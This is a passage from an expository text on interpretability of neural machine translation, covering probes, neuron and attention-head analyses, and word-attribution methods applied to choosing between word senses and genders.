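A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's hidden states. To build one for "search", a researcher collects English sentences that contain the verb and labels each with its sense. She runs them through a finished translation model, whose parameters stay fixed from then on, and saves the hidden state $h$ at "search" after one chosen layer. The simplest probe multiplies this vector by a vector $u$ of its own, adds a number $b$ and turns the result into a probability:

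$$p(\text{inspect} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(u \cdot h + b))}$$

Training adjusts $u$ and $b$ until the probe gives the labelled senses a high probability. The researcher then scores the probe on sentences she kept out of its training.

Suppose, as an invented example, that "search" means "inspect" in 600 of 1,000 sentences. A probe that always predicts "inspect" is right 60 per cent of the time. A probe that reads only the word embedding, the vector with which "search" enters the network, can do no better, because that vector is the same in every sentence. If a probe on the third layer is right 90 per cent of the time, the first three layers must have added information from the context.

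A probe score shows only that such information is present at a certain layer, in a form the probe can extract. Selection, settling and cause all concern what the model does with it.

### From 410 sentences to 40,000 instances

In *Exploring Word Sense Disambiguation Abilities of Neural Machine Translation Systems*, Marvin and Koehn (2018) expected deeper encoders to separate senses better. They trained four recurrent English-French systems, with one to four encoder layers, on 2.1 million sentence pairs. They hand-labelled 426 sentences containing "right", "like", "last" or "case" and dropped 16 whose sense was unclear. A linear probe, trained on 80 per cent of the examples, predicted the sense from each system's top encoder layer. Its average accuracy over the four words was 76 per cent with one layer, 88 with two, 85 with three and 74 with four. Neither accuracy nor two measures of how tightly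 the hidden states of each sense cluster showed a trend with depth.

These figures are weak evidence. "Last" had the same sense in 91 of its 97 labelled sentences, so always choosing that sense would be right 94 per cent of the time, yet the probe was right only 84 per cent of the time on the one-layer and four-layer encoders. A fifth of the sentences with "right" is about 15, so one sentence changes the accuracy by over six points. Marvin and Koehn acknowledged the small sample as a limitation and added that the systems might determine a word's sense in the decoder instead.

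In *Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation*, Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2019) returned to the question with about a hundred times as much data. Their attention study from the previous year had led them to suspect that the encoder determines a word's sense, and a probe could test this more directly. They probed German-to-English and German-to-French systems using ContraWSD, a contrastive test set built around ambiguous German nouns.

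The probe received two vectors, one for the noun and one for a candidate translation, and predicted whether the candidate was correct in that sentence. In the running example, it would receive the hidden state at "search" and the vector for either "registrar" or "buscar". The probe could not have one output per sense because different nouns have different senses. For German to English, 7,359 sentences yielded 50,792 pairs of a noun and a candidate. Tang and colleagues set 10,000 pairs aside for development and testing and trained the probe on the rest ten times, with different random starting points.

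A probe on the Transformer's word embeddings, which can at best learn each noun's most frequent sense, was 63.2 per cent accurate. The first encoder layer produced most of the gain over the embeddings, and accuracy kept rising through the later layers to 97.2 per cent at the top. Tang and colleagues attributed the conflict with Marvin and Koehn's results partly to the amount of data. They also pointed out that Marvin and Koehn had compared the top layers of four separate systems, while their own study compared the layers of a single system.

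They also looked at the encoder's self-attention weights, averaged over the heads in each layer. In the first layer, 87 per cent of the ambiguous nouns gave their largest weight to their own position. From the second layer onward, the weight moved to the context, more so for ambiguous nouns than for nouns in general. So the first layer, where ambiguous nouns attended most to themselves, also produced most of the gain in probe accuracy. Either a little context was enough, or averaging hid a head that attended mainly to other words.

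### The corrected decoder result

Tang and colleagues also probed the last decoder layer, at the step where the model writes the noun's translation. In the published paper, the classifier did worse on the Transformer's decoder states than on its encoder states, which they called curious. They suggested that a decoder state needs other information to help choose one token from the whole vocabulary, and that this information might interfere with the classification.

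The real explanation was a bug in the code that generated the decoder's hidden states. *Erratum to Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation* reports the bug and gives new figures.

| Probe accuracy, per cent | German–English, recurrent | German–English, Transformer | German–French, recurrent | German–French, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embedding | 63.1 | 63.2 | 68.7 | 68.9 |
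| Top encoder layer | 94.2 | 97.2 | 91.7 | 95.6 |
| Decoder, as published | 97.9 | 91.2 | 95.1 | 91.6 |
| Decoder, corrected | 97.5 | 98.3 | 95.1 | 96.9 |

In the corrected results, the decoder does better than the encoder in all four systems. The erratum withdraws the claim that the decoder's effect depends on the type of network, but the abstract in the ACL Anthology, the field's online archive, still contains that claim.

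In the German-English Transformer, the encoder raises probe accuracy 34.0 points above that of the embeddings, and the decoder raises it another 1.1. Tang and colleagues concluded that the encoder does most of the disambiguation. These results are the most direct evidence for that view, but the comparison favours the encoder because accuracy has already reached 97.2 per cent before the decoder is measured. The decoder can then add at most 2.8 points, however much it contributes to the choice.

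The decoder's own figure may be too high for a different reason. Tang and colleagues obtained the hidden states by forcing the model to write the human translation, so each state could draw on the correct words before the noun. In French these often include an article whose gender rules out one of the senses, as "la" rules out "banco" in Spanish. A decoder that writes its own translation is not given these words.

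### When a readable sense goes unused

A probe learns from labelled examples, so a high score may reflect what the probe has learned instead of what the hidden states contain. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe that predicts them well has memorised which label goes with which word. They subtracted the accuracy on this control task from the accuracy on the real one and called the difference selectivity. A probe with low selectivity is weak evidence of what the hidden states contain, even if its accuracy on the real task is high.

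Tang and colleagues did not report a control task. Their embedding baseline partly replaces one, because a probe that had only memorised the nouns would score near 63 per cent. The baseline doesn't rule out a probe that had memorised sentences. Each German sentence supplied about seven instances, and they drew the test instances at random, so nearly every test sentence must also have appeared in training with other candidate translations. The hidden state at a noun is practically unique to its sentence, so a classifier could recognise the sentence and infer the answer from the candidates it had seen with it in training.

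Hewitt and Liang's random labels would not detect this, because they are assigned to words rather than sentences. A suitable control would pick a "correct" sense at random for each sentence and test how well the probe predicts the answers for the remaining candidates. Without such a control, we can't tell how much of the 34-point gain comes from the probe recognising sentences.

Even a perfectly selective probe leaves open whether the model uses what the probe reads. The last hidden state $h$ determines the choice between the two verbs through their logit difference:

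$$z_{\text{buscar}} - z_{\text{registrar}} = (w_{\text{buscar}} - w_{\text{registrar}}) \cdot h$$

The probe computes $u \cdot h$ instead. If $u$ is at right angles to $w_{\text{buscar}} - w_{\text{registrar}}$, changing $h$ along $u$ can reverse the probe's answer without changing the logit difference. The probe could then identify the sense correctly every time, even though the information it reads has no effect on the choice of verb. Hidden states in earlier layers are processed further before the logits are computed, but later layers may also discard the information the probe reads.

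Tang and colleagues conceded in the published paper that their probe tests only whether a classifier can extract the information. The erratum replaced the passage containing this caveat, but the caveat is still true.

Their probe was right 97.2 per cent of the time, while the Transformer in their 2018 study translated only 85.5 per cent of ambiguous nouns correctly. This gap does not show that the Transformer left information unused, because the models and the scoring differed. The probe judged one candidate at a time. If its errors were independent, it would judge all seven candidates for a sentence correctly only 82 per cent of the time.

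### Reading German words out of every layer

Xu, van Genabith and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Word Translations in the Transformer and Trading Decoder for Encoder Layers*, read the target words themselves, rather than their senses, out of each layer. They trained a Transformer with six encoder and six decoder layers to translate English into German, then froze it. Their probe consisted mainly of the model's own final scoring step. They added a trained 512 by 512 matrix before that step to convert the hidden states of the layer under study into a form that the scoring could use. They measured accuracy as the share of positions at which the top-ranked token matched the human translation.

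In the decoder, this is straightforward. The model receives the human translation up to some point, and the probe predicts the next token. The encoder's hidden states, however, follow the order of the English words, so the researchers had to assign them to German positions first. The network has 48 heads that attend from the decoder to the encoder. Xu and colleagues merged the weights of all 48 into one matrix $A$, in proportions that they trained together with the probe, and multiplied it with the matrix $E$ of encoder hidden states:

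$$T = A^{\top} E$$

Each row of $T$ mixes encoder states for one target position. In the Spanish example, the row for "registrar" would ideally consist mostly of the hidden state at "search".

The last two columns of the table show the decoder's accuracy when Xu and colleagues bypassed one of the two attention steps in the layer they were reading. Layer 0 is the word embedding.

| Layer | Encoder | Decoder | Decoder without attention to earlier target words | Decoder without attention to the source |
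|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.73 | 13.72 | | |
| 1 | 41.85 | 20.52 | 17.46 | 16.47 |
| 2 | 43.75 | 26.06 | 21.03 | 22.91 |
| 3 | 45.49 | 34.13 | 26.68 | 27.79 |
| 4 | 47.14 | 55.00 | 39.43 | 35.32 |
| 5 | 48.35 | 66.14 | 62.60 | 55.84 |
| 6 | 49.22 | 70.80 | 70.13 | 69.03 |

Four in ten German tokens can be read from the English embeddings, before any layer has processed the sentence. Some of these are names and punctuation that the two languages share, but the figure for Czech to English was similar, at 41.87 per cent. Xu and colleagues concluded that translation starts in the embeddings and continues through the encoder.

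That is easy to accept for an unambiguous word. For "search", however, the embedding would yield the same verb in every sentence, and only the encoder's layers could change it. All six layers together add 8.49 points, which includes improvements in grammatical form as well as sense. The decoder starts much lower because its layer 0 holds only the preceding German word, so the two columns do not allow a fair comparison of the encoder and decoder.

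The decoder column comes close to showing where the choice of word settles. Most of the gain comes in layers 4 and 5, and losing attention to the source does the most damage in layer 4. But these are averages over all tokens, measured against a human translation rather than the model's own output. The trained matrix may also detect a word before the final scoring alone could rank it first. The test involved no selection, because the model was given every earlier word.

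Xu and colleagues responded to critics of probing, including Hewitt and Liang, by arguing that the parts they had trained were small and weak compared with the frozen classifier. They also repeated the experiment using an encoder with random parameters, but still took the alignment from the trained model. Accuracy was 23.66 per cent at both the embeddings and the top layer. So a probe can reach nearly half of the 49.22 per cent without a trained encoder, but the gain from layer to layer disappears. The control therefore supports the claim that encoder layers add something useful, but it also gives reason to treat the absolute percentages with caution.

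In another check, Xu and colleagues removed the decoder's layers and sent the converted encoder states straight to the final scoring, which produced German tokens in English word order. This output scored 48.6 on a version of BLEU that counts only single words, compared with 62.0 for the full model. Ordinary BLEU, which also rewards correct sequences, fell from 33.26 to 13.45. Much of a translation's vocabulary could therefore be read from the encoder, but very little of its syntax.

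If the lower decoder layers add so little, a network might do without them. Xu and colleagues trained new models with more encoder layers and fewer decoder layers. A model with ten encoder layers and two decoder layers scored 28.47 BLEU, slightly above the 27.96 of a model with six of each, and translated 2.3 times as fast. With eleven and one, BLEU fell to 27.02. A larger model with eighteen and four reached 29.38.

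They then probed the model with two decoder layers. Accuracy rose from 14.04 per cent at the decoder's embeddings to 37.42 after the first layer and 68.77 after the second, an increase that had taken six layers in the original network. The layer at which "buscar" becomes the leading candidate therefore depends on the network's layout. It may be layer 4 in one network and layer 2 in another of nearly the same quality that has only two decoder layers.

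### Translation without an encoder

The strongest test of the encoder's role is to remove it, as Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2019) did in *Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification*. They trained Transformers whose decoder attends directly to the source embeddings. In these models, the vector for "search" is the same in every sentence except for information about its position, so if "car" makes the model prefer "registrar", that preference has to arise in the decoder.

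Removing the encoder made translation worse, though less than one might expect. From Finnish to English, a model without an encoder scored 15.9 BLEU, compared with 18.9 for the standard model with six encoder layers. A single encoder layer raised the score to 17.6, recovering more than half of the loss, which fits the probing result that the first layer contributes most. Network size was not the main reason for the drop, because a smaller Transformer with an encoder still scored 18.2. From German to English, removing the encoder lowered BLEU from 32.6 to 29.5.

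The decoder apparently compensated in part for the missing encoder. Its attention was spread more evenly over the source words than in the standard model, as it would be if the decoder had to collect the context itself. On Finnish-English, the encoder-free Transformer also scored 15.9 BLEU, the same as a recurrent system with an encoder.

The probes make it likely that in an ordinary encoder-decoder, most of the information about a noun's sense is available before the decoder starts. They don't show that the decoder relies on this information, and the encoder-free models suggest that a decoder can learn to do much of the disambiguation without an encoder. However, Tang and colleagues measured only BLEU, so it is unknown how many of the encoder-free models' extra errors were wrong senses. These models were also trained without an encoder from the start, so they don't show which parts of the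 standard model caused it to produce a particular word.

### Single neurons

In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) searched within layers for single neurons that matter. Their networks were recurrent, so a neuron is one of the 500 numbers in an encoder hidden state. They trained 15 models to translate from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish on United Nations documents, and three more that only reproduced the English.

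They started from the assumption that separately trained models develop similar neurons for the properties that matter most. One of their rankings scores neuron $i$ of model $m$ by its highest correlation $\rho$ with any neuron $j$ of any other model:

$$\text{score}(i, m) = \max_{j,\; m' \neq m} \left| \rho\left(x_i^{m}, x_j^{m'}\right) \right|$$

The ranking needs no labelled sentences. To test it, Bau and colleagues set neurons to zero before the decoder ran. In an English-Spanish model, erasing the top 50 neurons lowered the BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 to 3. Another method ranked directions, which are combinations of many neurons. Erasing only five of the top directions lowered the score by 15 points. Many of these directions corresponded to the identity of the current word, which suggests that information about a particular word is spread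 over many neurons.

Individual neurons responded to simpler properties. The position of a word in the sentence explained 92 per cent of the variation in one neuron. Others responded to text inside brackets, to months, or to numbers at the start of a sentence. A neuron in an English-Arabic model distinguished present from past tense, including irregular forms such as "held". It also reacted weakly to plural nouns such as "videos", presumably because of the final "s".

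Next, Bau and colleagues tried to change translations by changing neurons. They took the average activation $\mu_1$ for the property they wanted to remove and $\mu_2$ for the one they wanted to obtain, and replaced the neuron's value with

$$\alpha = \mu_1 + \beta(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$$

where the number $\beta$ sets the size and direction of the change. With a single neuron they turned the past tense into the present in 67 per cent of cases, and the present into the past in 49 per cent. At the best setting this cost about two BLEU points. For singular and plural, five neurons together succeeded in only 37 per cent of cases, and for gender in 21 per cent. Modifying still more neurons did not help, so Bau and colleagues suspected that these properties are more widely distributed than tense.

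Unlike a probe, this experiment tests cause, because the researchers altered a neuron and a different verb form came out. One of their examples, chosen for its clarity, comes close to showing a neuron that separates the senses of an ambiguous word, though they were not looking for one. By changing a neuron they had selected for grammatical gender, they turned the translation of "parties" in "The interested parties" from the feminine "partes" to the masculine "partidos". This also changed the meaning, since "partes" are the parties to a dispute or a contract, while "partidos" are usually political parties. If a similar change turned "registrar" into "buscar", that would show that the neuron can affect the verb, but not that it represents the sense.

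### Attention heads

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, estimated how much each of the 48 attention heads in a Transformer encoder contributed to the logit of the top-ranked token. A few heads in each layer contributed far more than the rest, and most of these had recognisable roles. At least 90 per cent of the time, positional heads gave their largest weight to the word directly before or after the current one. One head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. Syntactic heads attended to grammatically related words.

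The relation between a verb and its object connects "search" and "car". In an English-Russian model trained on news data, the best head for this relation gave its largest weight to the verb's object in 78 per cent of cases. A rule that always picked the word at the most common distance from the verb would have been right in 41 per cent. In a model trained on film subtitles, the figures were 61 and 46 per cent. Such a head could carry information about "car" to the hidden state at "search", where a probe would find it. But Voita and colleagues did not check whether such a head helps a model choose between senses.

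To find out which heads a model needs, they multiplied the output of each head by a gate $g_i$ and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \left(1 - P(g_i = 0)\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary training objective. A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates, and a closed gate removes its head. Voita and colleagues closed 38 of the 48 encoder heads in the English-Russian news model, which lowered its score by 0.15 BLEU. The subtitle model stayed within 0.25 BLEU of its original score with only four heads left. Pruning removed the heads with recognisable roles last.

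When gates covered the whole network, they removed the encoder's heads first and the heads that connect decoder and encoder last. In the decoder, the remaining heads that attend to earlier target words were mainly in the lower layers, and those that attend to the source were mainly in the higher ones. This roughly agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that the source matters more than the preceding target words in the upper half of the decoder.

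The original model may still have used the 38 heads, because the encoder's remaining parameters continued to train during pruning and some functions moved. Positional heads, for example, began to follow syntactic relations as well. The experiment therefore shows that a model with ten encoder heads can translate almost as well, but not what would happen if someone switched off 38 heads and changed nothing else. Models trained from scratch with few heads also did worse than pruned models with the same number. For the sparsest news model, the scores were 28.41 and 28.90 BLEU respectively. The extra heads therefore appear to help during training even when the finished model can do without them.

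*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) suggests why specialisation and redundancy go together. In its simplified mathematical model, a network with $H$ heads that has to detect $F$ hidden features can lose about $H - F$ heads without much harm, which leaves roughly one head per feature. The number of features in real sentences is unknown, so we can't use this result to predict how many heads a translation model needs for the senses of "search".

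BLEU is too coarse to settle that either, because it averages over a whole test set and a wrong verb in a five-word question hardly changes it. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) also cites evidence that a head's effect can depend on the context and on the other heads. A head whose removal barely lowers the average score might therefore still determine whether the system chooses "buscar" or "registrar" in the officer's question.

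## From 2017: tracing a choice back to words in the text and sentences in the training data

Researchers who train probes or prune attention heads want to know which part of a network matters for a translation. From 2017 onward, others asked which words in the text had moved the model towards its choice, regardless of which parts of the network were involved. For "Can I search the car?", such a study might find that "car" raised the score of "registrar" and that "Can" made no difference.

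An input attribution scores each input token by how much it contributed to one output token. The input includes the English sentence and the Spanish already written, such as "¿Puedo". Li and colleagues' subtraction is a simple attribution. It replaces a source word's vector with zeros and records how far the probability of a target word falls. This requires access to the model's probabilities and a separate run for every word.

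### Changing the sentence and watching the translation

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017), in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, needed only the text that a system returns. Their method therefore also works on a commercial translation app whose model outsiders can't inspect. A separate network writes variations of the source sentence, and the system translates each one. A statistical model then estimates which source words have to be present for a given target word $y_j$ to appear:

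$$P(y_j \in \tilde{y} \mid \tilde{x}) = \sigma(\theta_j \cdot \phi(\tilde{x}))$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is a variation and $\tilde{y}$ is its translation. The vector $\phi(\tilde{x})$ has a one for each original word that remains in the variation and a zero for each that doesn't, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. A large positive entry in $\theta_j$ links a source word to $y_j$. The last step sorts the words into groups so that as few strong links as possible connect words in different groups.

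For the car question, the variations might include "Can I search the web?" and "Can I sell the car?". If "buscar" appears whenever the question contains "search", whatever the object, the link from "search" to "buscar" will be strong and the link from "car" will be weak.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested their method on a case with a known answer by planting a false association in a training set. They took about 6,000 English-French sentence pairs in which the French used the informal "tu", put "However" at the start of the English, and added a million pairs without that word. The resulting model translated "However, you might think this is good" with "tu", and the method linked "however" strongly to "tu" and its verb "peux". When they removed "However" from the sentence, the model switched to the formal register, which confirmed that the method had found the planted cause.

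With ordinary sentences, nobody knows the answer in advance, and the quality of the variations matters more. For "Students said they looked forward to his class", the network produced "Students said they looked forward to his period" but also "What having they: visit to his language?". The translation of a nonsensical sentence is poor evidence about the original. Variations that omit "car" may also omit other words, which makes it hard to separate the effect of each word.

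### Slopes instead of substitutions

With access to the network, a researcher can calculate how quickly the probability of a target word changes as the vector of a source word changes slightly. This rate is the gradient. Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, multiplied it by the word's embedding $e_k$:

$$\psi(x_k, y_t) = \frac{\partial\, p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)}{\partial e_k} \cdot e_k$$

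The product estimates what Li and colleagues measured. The two scores would be equal if the probability fell at a constant rate while the embedding shrank to zero. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all source words.

But the rate is rarely constant. Ding and colleagues tested the score on three types of network, measuring alignment error rate on human translations from German to English. The convolutional network in the table combines each word with its neighbours within a fixed-width window.

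| Alignment error rate, per cent | Convolutional | Recurrent | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 38.5 | 42.8 | 53.4 |
| Gradient times embedding | 33.1 | 47.5 | 77.7 |
| The same, averaged over noisy copies | 27.3 | 31.4 | 36.4 |

In the Transformer, the plain gradient did much worse than attention. Ding and colleagues then used SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several copies of the input, in this case 30, each with random noise added to its embeddings. This cut the error rate by more than half. They concluded that a Transformer's output is so irregular around almost any input that the gradient at a single point is misleading. Adding the same noise did not improve attention weights. They had chosen the amount of noise using 30 of the test sentences, which slightly favours the Transformer's figure.

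An older gradient score, from 2016, averages absolute values and so ignores whether a word made a choice more or less likely. In one sentence, the German "nur" (only) had no counterpart in the human translation. The older score linked it to "should", whereas Ding and colleagues' score for that link was strongly negative. Yet with smoothing, both scores had the same alignment error rate on the Transformer, 36.4 per cent. Someone explaining the choice of "buscar" needs to know whether "car" made it more or less likely, but alignment error rate barely reflects that difference. Ding and colleagues advised against using word alignment as a benchmark for such methods and recommended tasks with a clear answer, such as subject-verb agreement.

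He, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*, dealt with the changing slope by adding up gradients along a path. The path starts from a sentence in which every embedding is zero and ends at the real one. With $F$ as the probability of the target word and $e$ as all the embeddings together, the contribution of word $k$ is

$$\text{IG}_k = e_k \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha e)}{\partial e_k}\, d\alpha$$

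They approximated this integral, known as integrated gradients, with 300 steps. In one example, a Transformer translated "It has always taken place" as "Elle a toujours eu lieu". The noun "place" contributed 0.42 to the French verb form "eu" (had), more than the 0.24 from the verb "taken".

To check the scores, He and colleagues blanked out the highest-ranked source words and measured the loss in translation quality. With five words blanked, a Chinese-English Transformer lost 55 per cent of its BLEU score. Blanking words picked by integrated gradients caused a loss over four points larger than blanking random words, and about one point larger than blanking words picked by attention. The methods ranked in the same order when the researchers deleted the words or swapped them for others of the same grammatical class.

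This is better evidence than alignment, because it tests what the model does when a word is missing. But the scores were totals over the whole output sentence, so a word could rank low and still determine one verb. He and colleagues considered Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's method complicated to implement, so they used attention scores as a stand-in for it and did not compare it directly with their own.

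### Dividing the credit between source and target

Gradient scores for different words have no fixed total, so they can't show what share of a choice came from the English and what share from the Spanish already written. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, used a method that conserves the total. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the logit of the top-ranked token and passes it back through the network, layer by layer. If neuron $i$ adds the amount $z_{ij}$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer, then, leaving out constant terms, its relevance is

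$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}^{+}}\, R_j$$

where the plus sign means that negative amounts count as zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron with relevance 1 receives 3 from a neuron that carries information about "search", 1 from one that carries "¿Puedo" and −2 from one that carries "car". The shares are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. At the input, the shares of all source and target tokens still sum to one.

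Voita and colleagues trained English-French Transformers on datasets of 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs. Models trained on more data relied more on the source and concentrated on fewer of its words. They also relied more on the source when they continued their own translations than when they continued human ones, perhaps because model translations are simpler and keep closer to the source's word order.

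In the invented example, "car" counted against the chosen word but got a share of zero, the same as a word with no effect. Voita and colleagues had tried giving negative amounts equal weight, but dropped this because the resulting heat maps did not look reasonable. A map that looks unreasonable may still describe the network correctly. Ding and colleagues doubted that relevance propagation is mathematically sound for attention.

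Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, divided the credit geometrically. The output of an attention step, $\tilde{x}_i$, is a sum of vectors, one from each position $j$, plus constants. Their method, ALTI+, gives most credit to the vector $T_i(x_j)$ that lies closest to the sum:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\left(0,\; \lVert \tilde{x}_i \rVert_1 - \lVert \tilde{x}_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\; \lVert \tilde{x}_i \rVert_1 - \lVert \tilde{x}_i - T_i(x_k) \rVert_1\right)}$$

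Double bars with a subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If the output is (3, 1) and two positions supply (2, 1) and (1, 0), their distances from the output are 1 and 3. Subtracting these from 4, the size of the output, leaves 3 and 1, and dividing each by their total gives shares of 0.75 and 0.25. ALTI+ then multiplies the shares along each route through the layers and adds the products.

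By this measure, a word contributes only 41 per cent of the content of its own hidden state in the last encoder layer of a German-English Transformer, and 47 per cent in a multilingual one. Other words in the sentence contribute the rest. The alignment error rate was 38.8 per cent, compared with 47.7 per cent for the attention weights of the same layer.

ALTI+ stops at the last hidden state, before the model scores any words. It therefore gives one set of shares per step, so "buscar" and "registrar" would get the same explanation. Ferrando and colleagues list this as a limitation compared with gradient methods.

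### Translations that have lost contact with the source

A method that can't separate two verbs can still detect a hallucination, a fluent translation that has little to do with the source. Ferrando and colleagues produced hallucinations on purpose by inserting a marker for an unknown word at the start of the target text. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it scored at most 3 BLEU with the marker and at least 20 without it. The source's share of the influence on the translation dropped sharply in these hallucinations. It was also noticeably lower when the multilingual model translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa than into French or Spanish. Ferrando and colleagues suspected that the model processes text in languages with little training data much as it processes a disturbed beginning, but they called for further research.

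Voita and colleagues traced the problem partly to training. A standard model is trained with only correct human text before each word it predicts, so it learns to rely on that text. They compared it with a model trained by minimum risk training, which scores the model's own complete translations. When they gave both models the beginning of an unrelated sentence, the source had a larger share of the influence on the second model's predictions.

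Artificially induced hallucinations are easier to detect than natural ones, which a model produces on its own. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, studied natural ones and flagged translations with a low source contribution. This doubled the accuracy of detection for the most severe cases. An external tool that compares the meaning of the source sentence with that of its translation did better still.

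Neither method would flag "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", because the model may rely on "search" as heavily when it picks the wrong verb, "buscar", as when it picks the right one.

### Why "buscar" and not "registrar"

To explain a choice between two words, an attribution has to score the difference between them. Yin and Neubig (2022) proposed this for language models in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. One version removes word $k$ and measures how far the logit difference moves:

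$$S_k = \left(z_{\text{buscar}} - z_{\text{registrar}}\right)_{x} - \left(z_{\text{buscar}} - z_{\text{registrar}}\right)_{x_{k \to 0}}$$

A positive score means the word pushed the system towards "buscar", and a negative score means it pushed the system towards "registrar". The gradient version takes the slope of the logit difference instead of the slope for one candidate.

In the running example, the model gave "buscar" a probability of 0.55 and "registrar" 0.35 after "¿Puedo", a logit difference of 0.45. The probabilities in this table are also invented.

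| Word removed | buscar | registrar | Fall in probability of "buscar" | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| search | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| car | 0.70 | 0.15 | −0.15 | −1.09 |

An ordinary attribution for "buscar" ranks "search" far above the other words. This is true but unhelpful, because "search" supports "registrar" almost as strongly. The contrastive score for "search" is therefore close to zero, and "car" stands out as the word that matters to the choice. "Car" favoured "registrar", but too weakly for the system to choose it.

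None of these words favoured "buscar" by more than 0.01. The model appears to prefer that verb for "search" by default, a preference that no word in the sentence explains. The scores also depend on how the researcher removes a word. Replacing "car" with "house" instead of zeros might shrink the score for "car" to almost nothing, because people search houses too.

Yin and Neubig found that contrastive explanations gave people a clearer idea of a model's predictions than ordinary ones. When a model chose a pronoun of the wrong gender, names and pronouns of that gender elsewhere in the text had often influenced the choice.

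### Comparing the model's words with people's

If an attribution is right and the model translates sensibly, the highest-scoring words should often be the ones a translator would point to. *Do Context-Aware Translation Models Pay the Right Attention?* (Yin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) introduced SCAT, a dataset of 14,000 English-French translations in which professional translators marked the words that helped them choose an ambiguous pronoun. Yin and colleagues compared the marked words with the attention weights of translation models, then trained models to give those words more weight. This training can help a model, but its agreement with the translators is then weak evidence of how it chooses words, because it was trained to agree with them.

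SCAT starts from words that people already know to be ambiguous. PECoRe, the method Sarti and colleagues present in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (2024), instead finds the target words that depend on context by comparing the model's predictions with and without the surrounding text. It then uses contrastive attribution to trace each of those words to particular words in the context. If an officer had said "There may be drugs in it" before asking about the car, PECoRe could show whether that remark changed the verb and whether "drugs" was responsible. Sarti and colleagues compared the results with human annotations and also applied the method to unannotated translations.

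Grammatical gender is a convenient test because a translator working from English into German, French or Italian often has to choose a gender that the English doesn't specify. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had already found such choices in Microsoft's Azure translation service, which translated a charming dancer as feminine and a talented doctor as masculine. Their method linked "charming" to the feminine noun "danseuse" and "doctor" to the masculine "ce" (this), connections that grammar doesn't explain.

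In *What Triggers my Model?* (2025), Hackenbuchner, Tezcan and Daems applied contrastive attribution to 60 natural English sentences about a person of unspecified gender, such as a writer or a consumer. They translated the sentences into German with OPUS-MT, a freely available encoder-decoder, and wrote a second version of each translation with the other gender. They calculated the contrastive scores at the first token where the two versions differed, often an article such as "der" or "die". For each sentence, twenty people had marked the words that shaped their impression of the person's gender.

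An attribution gives every word some score, so Hackenbuchner and colleagues had to decide which scores were high enough to count. They tried four rules, three of them with a range of thresholds.

| Rule for a word that counts | Best threshold | Overlap with people's words |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest-scoring share of words | Top 5% | 81.67% |
| Highest-scoring word only | (none) | 81.67% |
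| Score above a fixed value | 0.06 | 78.72% |
| Top words that together reach a share of the sentence's total score | 20% | 83.33% |

In a sentence about a Scotch maker and a consumer, the last rule selected "scotch", "maker" and "engage" as the triggers for the consumer's gender. Hackenbuchner and colleagues adopted this rule because it agreed best with people, so the 83.33 per cent figure isn't an independent test of agreement. A word counted as a match if even one of the twenty annotators had marked it. When at least two had to mark it, the overlap fell to 68.33 per cent. A comparison with randomly chosen words would help, because twenty people can mark much of a twenty-word sentence between them. The researchers had also removed punctuation, articles, the noun for the person and the end-of-sentence marker, which was among the highest-scoring tokens.

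The model and the annotators made different choices despite the overlap in words. The model used the masculine in 88.3 per cent of sentences, whereas in a third of them most annotators perceived the person as female. As with "buscar", a list of influential words does not explain the default. People also drew on words grammatically further from the noun, while most of the model's triggers were directly connected to it.

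When the source does state a gender, a researcher can test directly whether the model uses it. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna et al., 2025) tested English-Italian models on pairs of sentences that differed only in a pronoun such as "he" or "she". In most cases the models ignored the pronoun and followed the stereotype for the occupation. When the pronoun contradicted the stereotype, they followed masculine pronouns more consistently than feminine ones. The encoder's attention weights responded to both kinds of pronoun, diffusely for masculine ones and in a more concentrated way for feminine ones, even though the pronoun often failed to change the translation. The paired sentences are stronger evidence than the attention weights because they show what happens to the translation when the pronoun changes.

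### From words to training sentences

A default preference for "buscar" or for masculine nouns must come from training, so the next step is to find which training sentences produced it. The direct test is to remove a sentence, retrain the model and see whether the logit difference changes. With millions of sentences, retraining once for each would take too much compute.

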